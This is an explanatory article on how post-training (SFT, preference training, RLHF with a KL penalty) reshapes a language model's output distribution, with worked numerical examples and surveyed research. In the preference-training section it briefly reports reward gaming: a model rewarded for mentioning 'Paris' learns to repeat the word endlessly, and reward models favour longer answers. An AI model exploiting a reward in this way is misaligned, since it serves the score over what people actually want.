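# How post-training shifts a language model's output distribution, and the trade-offs it creates

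## What a language model's output distribution is and how post-training changes it

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training makes the model answer questions, follow instructions and, in recent systems, work through long technical problems. Both phases adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how probable each piece of text is. A model's output distribution is the full set of probabilities it gives to the possible replies to a prompt. Researchers often ask how far post-training merely reweights replies the base model could already give, and what the model loses as a result.

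### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

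To produce text, the program picks one token, appends it to the text and computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives in this form:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

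In the example above, "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The last factor for a complete reply is the probability of a special token that ends the text, so the distribution also covers length. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, describe the distribution as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token and each path from root to leaf is a complete reply. Post-training changes the tree's depth as well as its width, since post-trained models often write longer and more structured replies than base models.

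A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to each token compound over a long reply. If each token in a 200-token reply has probability 0.90, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. If each token's probability rises to 0.92, the reply becomes about 81 times as likely. This is one reason why a modest amount of training can greatly change which replies a model produces, and why researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the products into sums.

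The decoding method determines how the program uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text is generic, often repetitive, and identical every time for the same prompt. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability. This produces strange sentences fairly often, because the tail of the distribution contains many odd tokens whose small probabilities add up.

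The usual compromise is to adjust the temperature, τ, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The program divides every logit by τ before applying the softmax, which is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At τ = 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10, the probabilities of the four words all lie between 0.23 and 0.27.

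Some current products no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Release notes* still describe requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature. Without the setting, users can flatten or sharpen the distribution that training produced only by rewording the prompt.

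### How a base model responds to a question

A base model's probabilities reflect the kinds of text in which a prompt tends to appear, and a question on its own often appears among other questions. In Lambert's example, a base model continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a post-trained model answers with Paris. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 following the same question with "(2 points)", as if the question were from an exam. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) includes another example from early work with GPT, in which the model followed a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

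Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It output "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the same Llama family, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, but they differ in the surrounding text and in when the model ends the reply. This contrast is smaller than it used to be, because base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the data used late in pretraining, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject.

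A base model will answer a question if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. For example, Jurafsky and Martin put the letter Q before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the letter A after it. "Charles" should then be a very likely next token, followed by "Darwin". A prompt like this changes the text on which the probabilities depend, whereas post-training changes the weights, so its effect carries over to every user who types a plain question.

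### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model learns to reproduce example replies to prompts. In preference training, a person or another AI model judges which of two or more replies to the same prompt is better, and the model learns from those judgements. The best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to predict the judgements, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on them without a separate model to predict them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests.

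The proportions of data used at each stage have changed a good deal. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for its model of human preferences and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, released in 2024, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek reordered the stages for its R1 model, starting with SFT on worked reasoning, followed by a long run of RLVR, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and then reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with human preferences.

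Several newer recipes train separate specialist models and merge them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which trains one student model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the student has sampled. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Claims about post-training in general therefore need some care, because a study of SFT on a small open model may be weak evidence about a system that has gone through a dozen further rounds of training.

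### A worked example: naming a pet

Suppose a base model has only four possible replies to the prompt "Name a good pet": "dog" with probability 0.40, "cat" with 0.20, "rabbit" with 0.10 and a rambling non-answer with 0.30. (In a real model, each would stand for a large family of differently worded texts.) The probabilities must sum to one both before and after training, so no method can make one reply more likely without making another less likely. If training raises "dog" to 0.60, the combined probability of the other three falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

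In practice, it matters which replies lose probability. If training cuts the non-answer to 0.125 and the three pets share the freed probability in proportion to what they had, "dog" ends up at 0.50, "cat" at 0.25 and "rabbit" at 0.125. "Dog" is still twice as likely as "cat" and four times as likely as "rabbit", so the tuned model answers more often without changing the relative probabilities of the pets. Another training run might also cut the non-answer to 0.125 but give "dog" 0.80, "cat" 0.05 and "rabbit" 0.025. A test that only counted usable answers would give both tuned models 87.5%.

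Lowering the temperature cannot replace either training run. If each reply were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would change the base model's probabilities to about 0.53 for "dog", 0.13 for "cat" and 0.03 for "rabbit", but leave the non-answer at exactly 0.30. Lowering the temperature favours replies that are already probable, whether or not they are good. Training can single out the non-answer because the examples, judgements or checks carry information about which replies people want.

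### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same replies, the definition is:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all replies of P(reply) × ln( P(reply) / Q(reply) )

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over replies drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under P to its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The table shows the calculation in both directions for the first of the two training runs above.

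| Reply | Base | Tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Term in KL(tuned, base) | Term in KL(base, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 0.500 | 1.25 | +0.112 | −0.089 |
| cat | 0.20 | 0.250 | 1.25 | +0.056 | −0.045 |
| rabbit | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1.25 | +0.028 | −0.022 |
| non-answer | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.42 | −0.109 | +0.263 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.086 | 0.106 |

The last digit of the totals reflects rounding. The 0.086 nats is the average evidence that each reply from the tuned model gives about which of the two models produced it. At that rate, someone reading the tuned model's replies would need about 35 of them on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they came from that model. The second training run, with "dog" at 0.80, is 0.341 nats from the base model, measured in the same direction. That is about four times as far for the same share of usable answers.

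The two directions give different values because each averages over a different model's replies. KL(base, tuned) puts a weight of 0.30 on the non-answer, the reply whose probability changed most, while KL(tuned, base) puts only 0.125 on it. If training removed the non-answer and kept the pets' relative probabilities the same, KL(tuned, base) would be 0.357 nats, but KL(base, tuned) would be infinite because the base model still gives a reply that the tuned model never does. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its direction, and KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that people often call it one.

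### How far reweighting goes

The third-to-last column of the table, tuned divided by base, gives the weight by which each base probability is multiplied to get the tuned model's probability. Strictly speaking, such weights always exist, because a softmax never returns exactly zero. A base model therefore gives some tiny probability to every string of tokens, including correct proofs that it is too unlikely to produce for anyone to ever see. The claim that post-training only reweights is informative only if it is limited to replies that the base model would produce in a realistic number of attempts. A reply with probability 0.001 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, while a reply with probability one in a billion has about a one in a million chance.

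Early post-training fits the view that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach the model much that is new. Lambert calls this the elicitation view and supports it with OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions when the developers updated only the post-training. The gain shows how much better post-training can improve results from the same base model, but it does not by itself show whether the abilities were drawn out or added, since better post-training data could do either.

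*Represented but misread* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared base and post-trained models from six families using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For negated statements, the probes separated true from false perfectly in every model, but two base models answered badly. On a scale where zero means that the answers do not separate true statements from false ones, the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.80 and the Apertus base model scored −0.88, meaning that its answers separated them in the wrong direction. SFT fixed both models' answers, and the probes remained perfect throughout. On statements about a wide range of facts, where missing knowledge was the limit, answers barely changed between base and post-trained versions, except in OLMo 3, where both the answers and the probes got somewhat worse. In these tests, then, training improved answers where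 the model already had the information but did not supply missing facts. The tests covered only the narrow task of judging short statements, so they are weak evidence about skills that need hundreds of correct steps in a row.

The modest reading is most doubtful for those longer skills. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed that alignment teaches a model little beyond which formats to use. Lambert considers that too strong, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for lighter post-training. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and the share has been growing since. In the March talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning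 from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) still treats it as an open question whether more reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has or teaches it new ones.

Post-training has side effects partly because probabilities must sum to 1 and partly because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. Probability that moves to "dog" may come from "cat" and "rabbit" as easily as from the non-answer. Training on questions about pets can also change the probabilities of replies about tax law or Python, even if the developer never looked at those. For example, training InstructGPT on customers' requests lowered its scores on some academic language tasks. OpenAI reduced the drop by mixing a little of GPT-3's original pretraining data into the reinforcement learning, which worked better than increasing the penalty on KL divergence.

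## Supervised fine-tuning: raising the probability of example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example replies, uses the same loss as pretraining, the loss being the number that training tries to reduce. It adds up the negative logarithm of the probability of each token in the example reply:

loss = −ln P(token 1 | prompt) − ln P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) − … − ln P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

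The token losses for a reply add up to −ln P(reply | prompt). A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each probability is conditioned on the example's earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else, so in ordinary SFT the model never continues from its own text during training.

### One training step

Write z for a token's score (its logit) and p for its probability. The softmax makes ln p equal to z minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores, so the loss at one position is:

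loss = −z(example token) + ln( sum over all tokens of exp(z) )

The slope of this loss is p − 1 with respect to the example token's score, and p with respect to any other token's score. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves against the slope. With a step of size η:

- the example token's score rises by η × (1 − p);
- every other token's score falls by η × p, where p is that token's own probability.

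The other tokens' scores fall by a total equal to the rise in the example token's score. If the example token has probability 0.99, its score rises by only 0.01η, where η is the step size, but at probability 0.01 it rises by 0.99η. SFT therefore changes the model most where the examples differ from what it would have written.

The table shows one step of size 1 for the pet example, with each of the four replies treated as a single token and "cat" as the training example.

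| Reply | Before | Change in score | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| cat | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| rabbit | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| non-answer | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

"Dog" lost about 35% of its probability and the rambling non-answer lost 28%, even though "dog" is as good an answer as "cat". The training example doesn't show whether the other replies are good or bad. Each one's score falls in proportion to its previous probability, so the most probable alternative loses the largest fraction of its probability. Repeating this step on "cat" alone would bring the probability of "cat" close to 1.

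A real model cannot move each score separately, because the same weights produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out how a step on one example changes the probability of a different reply. The change depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the example, and on how far the scores of the two replies depend on the same weights in the same way. In their illustration, training a small network to classify handwritten digits on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for similar-looking images of other digits, such as a 9.

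In the same way, SFT on one reply slightly raises the probability of similar replies. Training on "A cat makes a good pet" could raise the probability of "A dog makes a good pet", an effect that the four-reply example cannot show. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this spillover explains some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the example reply to another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same analysis to preference training and reinforcement learning, where some steps also directly lower the probability of replies.

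### Copying the spread of the data

A training set usually contains many different replies. Suppose that 50% of the examples for the pet prompt are "dog", 30% are "cat" and 20% are "rabbit". Averaged over the examples, the step on each score is η × (the reply's share of the data − its current probability). For the base model, this is +0.10 for each of the three pets and −0.30 for the non-answer. The average step reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data, so a fully trained model would answer "dog" half the time.

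This holds generally. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out the standard derivation, which splits the average loss into two parts:

average loss = entropy of the data + KL(data, model)

The entropy is the average of −ln(share) over the replies in the data. It measures how unpredictable the replies are and does not depend on the model, so reducing the loss means reducing the KL divergence from the data to the model. In the pet example, the base model's average loss is 1.40 nats, of which 1.03 is entropy and 0.37 is KL divergence. Training can remove the KL divergence, but no model can have an average loss below 1.03 nats on these examples.

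Researchers call this direction the forward KL. It becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something in the data, so a model that minimises it has to cover all the examples, including the poor ones. If 5% of the replies to a prompt contain a certain mistake, the model with the lowest loss makes that mistake 5% of the time.

SFT therefore also has no built-in tendency to make answers less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, test this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are identical. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible replies, which is 0.30 for the base model in the pet example and 0.38 for the training data. Dividing the model's figure by the data's gives a collision ratio of 0.79. A ratio below 1 means the model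 is more varied than the data; here, the non-answer accounts for the extra variety. The earlier model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.80 has a ratio of 1.73, so its replies repeat far more often than those in the data.

The two collision probabilities provably differ by at most the square root of KL(data, model). As SFT brings the KL divergence towards zero, the difference in variety must therefore approach zero too. This bound is of little use for long replies, because KL divergence adds up over tokens, and once the total reaches one nat, the bound allows any difference.

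Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, all of which had already been through some post-training, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, where 1 means answers as varied as those of real respondents, so their answers were much less varied. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

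The answer distributions also moved closer to the human ones, which the collision ratio alone could not show because quite different answers could produce the same ratio. The median share of probability that would have to move to match the respondents' distribution fell from 32–76% to 6–11%.

Small training sets sometimes made the ratio worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before recovering with more data. In a second experiment, the models wrote Python programs, and the researchers compared the structure of the code because two long programs are almost never identical. Before SFT, two models wrote programs that were more varied than those people had submitted, and two wrote less varied ones. SFT on the human programs moved all four models towards the human level of variety.

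These conditions are favourable because the surveys supply many human answers to the same question. Many SFT datasets have only one reply per prompt, and the loss on such a dataset is lowest when the model gives that reply all the probability. Any remaining variety depends on what the model learns from similar prompts and on when the developers stop training. Developers may also want a uniform style. SFT can therefore reduce variety while still meeting its objective, as it did with Olmo 3.

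### Does SFT mainly change style?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to answer in. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without any preference training or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from online forums and how-to articles, 200 were written by the researchers in a uniform tone, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. People then compared replies from the resulting model, called LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's reply as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with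 GPT-4, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In further tests on a smaller model, training on better replies and more diverse prompts improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind had little effect.

This evidence is indirect, since a small dataset could still teach something substantial. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined token probabilities directly. They had a post-trained model, Llama 2 Chat, answer 1,000 prompts by always picking its most probable token. At each position they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chosen token. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly related to style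 or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Two other pairs of models, whose post-trained versions had gone through SFT but not RLHF, gave similar results.

Differences were largest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on. For instance, the base model could complete the answer fluently once a reply had opened with "Thank you for asking! The". Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training, using a prompt with instructions and three carefully styled examples. In their evaluation, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat the post-trained versions.

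This method may understate the change. Each test starts from text that the post-trained model has already written, so it measures agreement one token at a time. If positions were independent, 77.7% agreement per token would mean that the two models agree on ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. A 200-token reply would contain about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. The test also misses changes in probability that leave the ranking the same. In the pet example, "dog" ranks first at both 0.40 and 0.80, so the test would record no change even though the answers had become much less varied.

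### Objections and later tests

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) most directly challenges how LIMA measured success. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their replies using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the first copy in 84.4% of cases and the second in 0.24%. The people who rated LIMA may judge differently from GPT-4o, but the result shows that a conversational style can win comparisons even when most of the answers are wrong.

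Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to several thousand. They concluded that SFT improves reasoning as well as style. The results could also mean that the model slowly becomes more reliable at reasoning it could already do.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the two parts separately. They took base versions of Llama 2 and retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into token scores, to imitate the post-trained versions. Because the other layers stayed fixed, any improvement had to come from choosing different tokens based on the same internal processing. In their tests, this removed unsafe and toxic replies and recovered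 78% of post-training's improvement in truthfulness, but only 58% of its improvement in mathematics.

In one of their examples, the base model was asked for the total price of some pastries and simply added the three prices per dozen. With the new last layer, it correctly worked out the cost of each item step by step, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The fully post-trained model got the correct answer, $694. The step-by-step format improved the method, but correct arithmetic required changes deeper in the network. The split is not a clean measure of style, though, since a model might already have an ability that changing its last layer cannot bring out.

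Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague contrast between style and knowledge with a measure of information, the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score on a task. This length includes any prompt, training examples or added weights the program uses. A short program means that the model already contains most of what the task needs. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they search for short programs and report the shortest they find.

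The three base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested on GSM8K scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the result is strong evidence that the ability was already there. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs did not do much better. The researchers therefore accept the finding that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance, and defend only the narrower claim that a small amount of information can bring it to high performance.

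They also compared models before and after full post-training, and found that it made mathematical ability much easier to reach. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Post-training also raised the best score they could get from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Part of that gain may have come from training on problems similar to those in the test, because the post-training data of both models included GSM8K's training problems.

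Evidence is mixed on how well SFT teaches a model new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a model first fine-tuned on multi-step questions learned and used news from after its pretraining better than its base model did. But *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which using SFT to force new knowledge into a model made its answers less consistent and increased hallucinations. It also cites evidence that SFT changes how confident a model is in its replies more than where it stores facts. These findings are compatible if SFT helps a model use new information but is a poor way to supply much of it.

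The size of the change also depends on the examples. The 2023 comparisons used chat models, whose example replies were often close to what the base model could already write. In tests on mathematical reasoning, *SRFT* (2025) found that SFT moved a model's output distribution further from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and performed better. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, performance rose further while the distribution moved back towards the base model. This suggests that SFT had moved the model further than the task required. Such changes can also lower performance on tasks outside the training data.

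## Preference training: reweighting answers by reward

SFT on "cat" lowers the probability of "dog" along with that of the rambling non-answer, because the example contains no information about the other replies. In preference training, developers supply that information by turning many choices between pairs of replies into a reward, a number that scores any reply. The training aims for a distribution in which each reply's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

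### From choices to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each reply has a reward, and the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) / ( exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B) ) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

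Suppose people choose a real pet over the non-answer 73% of the time and split evenly between any two pets. A reward of 1 for each pet and 0 for the non-answer then fits their choices.

In practice, as Lambert explains, the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and reply. Its loss on each comparison is:

loss = −ln σ(reward of chosen reply − reward of rejected reply)

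Each training step widens the gap between the two rewards in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.5 if the rewards are equal, but only about 0.05 if the chosen reply's reward is already 3 higher. Developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because further passes cause overfitting. The finished reward model can score replies that nobody has compared, so developers can use it to train the language model on fresh samples.

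A single number per reply cannot represent disagreement between people. If half of them always prefer "dog" to "cat" and the other half always prefer "cat", the two replies get equal rewards, as they would if nobody had a preference.

### The objective and its optimum

RLHF uses the reward model to train the language model. The aim is to find the output distribution with the highest value of:

objective = average reward − β × KL(model in training, reference model)

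The reference model is this stage's starting point, usually the product of SFT. Beta (β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The reward and penalty terms are both averages over replies from the model in training, so a program can estimate them from the same samples. For each sampled reply, it takes the reward and subtracts β times the log of the ratio of the reply's new probability to its reference probability. The average of this log ratio is the reverse KL, in contrast to the forward KL of SFT. The reverse KL is large when the trained model often gives replies that the reference model rarely gives.

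To find the optimum, write p for a reply's probability under the model in training, q for its probability under the reference model and r for its reward. With both sums running over all possible replies, the objective is:

objective = sum of p × r − β × sum of p × ln( p / q )

Taking out a factor of −β and writing r/β as ln(exp(r/β)) gives:

objective = −β × sum of p × ln( p / (q × exp(r/β)) )

The products q × exp(r/β) do not generally add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide each product by it, which gives a proper distribution, p*:

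p* = q × exp(r/β) / Z

Replacing q × exp(r/β) with Z × p* turns the objective into:

objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(p, p*)

Z does not depend on p, so training can change only the second term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when p equals p*.

Fan reaches the same result with calculus, by finding the point where shifting a little probability from one reply to another no longer changes the objective. At that point, r − β × ln(p/q) has the same value for every reply. A reply with a higher reward gains probability until the penalty for adding more cancels its advantage.

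### The formula applied to the pet example

The table uses the base model as the reference model.

| Reply | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.494 | 0.570 |
| cat | 0.20 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.247 | 0.285 |
| rabbit | 0.10 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.123 | 0.142 |
| non-answer | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.136 | 0.003 |
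| Total | 1 | | 2.203 | 1 | 1 |

The three pets keep their 4:2:1 ratio at both values of beta. For any two replies A and B, the formula gives:

p*(A) / p*(B) = q(A) / q(B) × exp( (reward of A − reward of B) / β )

Equal rewards therefore leave the ratio unchanged. The training run in the earlier example that raised "dog" to 0.80 changed this ratio and scored lower on the objective as a result. At β = 1, the objective is 0.700 for the base model, 0.790 for the optimum and 0.534 for that run, which is worse than not training. The run's KL divergence from the base model, 0.341 nats, is almost the same as that of the optimum at β = 0.2, but that optimum gives the non-answer only 0.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the run.

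A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. But a softmax never gives exactly zero, so the limit in practice depends on β. A reply that is a billion times less likely than another needs a reward advantage of 20.7 × β to become equally likely. At β = 1, people would have to prefer it practically every time. At β = 0.2, the required advantage is about 4.1, which corresponds to a 98% preference, and at β = 0.05 a 74% preference would be enough. Training that only reweights replies can therefore change behaviour greatly if β is low.

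### Preference training as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence and then rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. In the pet example, the prior odds of a real answer are 7 to 3. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies them by 2.72, giving odds of about 6.3 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

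We can sample exactly from the β = 1 optimum without training by drawing replies from the base model, keeping every reply that names a real pet, and keeping each non-answer with probability exp(−1), about 37%. Korbak and colleagues make the same connection for the simplest case, a filter that discards every unacceptable reply and samples again. This filter leaves the relative probabilities of the acceptable replies unchanged and corresponds to the limit of the formula as β approaches zero.

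They contrast this with maximising reward alone. Without the penalty, any probability on a reply with less than the highest reward lowers the average reward, so the best possible model always gives the single highest-scoring reply. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this collapse, because it is the correct solution to the problem as stated. If several replies tie for the highest reward, any split of probability among them earns the same average, so a model that always answered "dog" would score as well as one that kept the 4:2:1 mix.

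Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code in which training on reward made text less fluent or less varied. In one example, Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a model for any text containing the word "Paris". The model learned to repeat "Paris" as often as possible, although one mention earned the full reward.

*RL with KL penalties* argues that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the KL penalty makes models degenerate, whereas generative distributional control, which fits a target distribution without maximising reward, gives results comparable with RLHF. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that RLHF is a special case of a broader family of distribution-matching methods.

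The argument gives a good reason for having a penalty but does not determine how strong it should be. Beta sets how much the evidence counts, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is of little help in choosing its value. The account also does not explain why average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments.

### Why stay close to web text?

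When two replies earn equal reward, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whether or not that ratio suits the user. In the pet example, "dog" stays four times as likely as "rabbit" only because the base model learned that ratio from its training text.

In an online discussion of the Bayesian argument, a commenter objected that a model should usually converge on the reply that looks best given what it knows, because a random choice is rarely the best one. If someone wants ten different suggestions, developers could reward variety directly. The commenter saw staying close to web text as a makeshift substitute for a reward that captures what people want, but still thought the penalty was useful in practice because it keeps the model trying different replies and slows the change enough for the reward model to remain accurate.

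Korbak replies, in his comments on *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, that web text may have value of its own because it contains human knowledge, ways of reasoning and values. If the base model is already roughly right, the reward only has to correct it. The reward model then needs to be accurate only on text that resembles web text, which is much easier than being accurate on everything. A Bayesian also shouldn't trust the reward blindly.

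There are good reasons for that distrust. Korbak and colleagues report that people comparing replies agreed with one another only 68% of the time in an early project on summaries and 72% of the time for InstructGPT. Reward models can also have systematic biases, such as giving longer answers higher scores.

Both sides therefore agree on keeping a penalty while rewards are imperfect, and disagree mainly about whether anyone would want it with a perfect reward. The objection seems correct for a sum, which has one right answer, so nobody needs a spread of answers. It is weaker for open-ended requests, where there may be no single best reply and a reward for variety is itself hard to specify. A full distribution has some uses even for questions with one answer. Korbak and colleagues note that it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that sampling several solutions and taking the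 most common answer can beat using the single most likely output.

### How closely training reaches the optimum

Reinforcement learning only approximates the distribution that the formula gives. The algorithm samples replies from the model, assigns each a reward, and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. If the pet model's four scores could change independently, the average first step would change each one by η × p × (reward − average reward), where η is the step size. Starting from the base model, whose average reward is 0.7, a step of size 1 would raise the score of "dog" by 0.12, "cat" by 0.06 and "rabbit" by 0.03, and lower the score of the non-answer by 0.21.

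All three pets have the same reward, but "dog" rises most because the model samples it most often. Its probability goes from 4 to about 4.4 times that of "rabbit". The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, but it pulls the ratio back towards 4 as training continues. A run that stops early can therefore end with a different mix from the one the formula gives, and without the penalty, nothing restores the original ratio.

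Training can also miss good replies that are rare. Suppose a good reply has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward 10β higher than every other reply. The formula raises its probability to 96%, but 100 samples have less than a 10% chance of including it. A reply that the model never samples earns no reward, so training cannot directly reinforce it.

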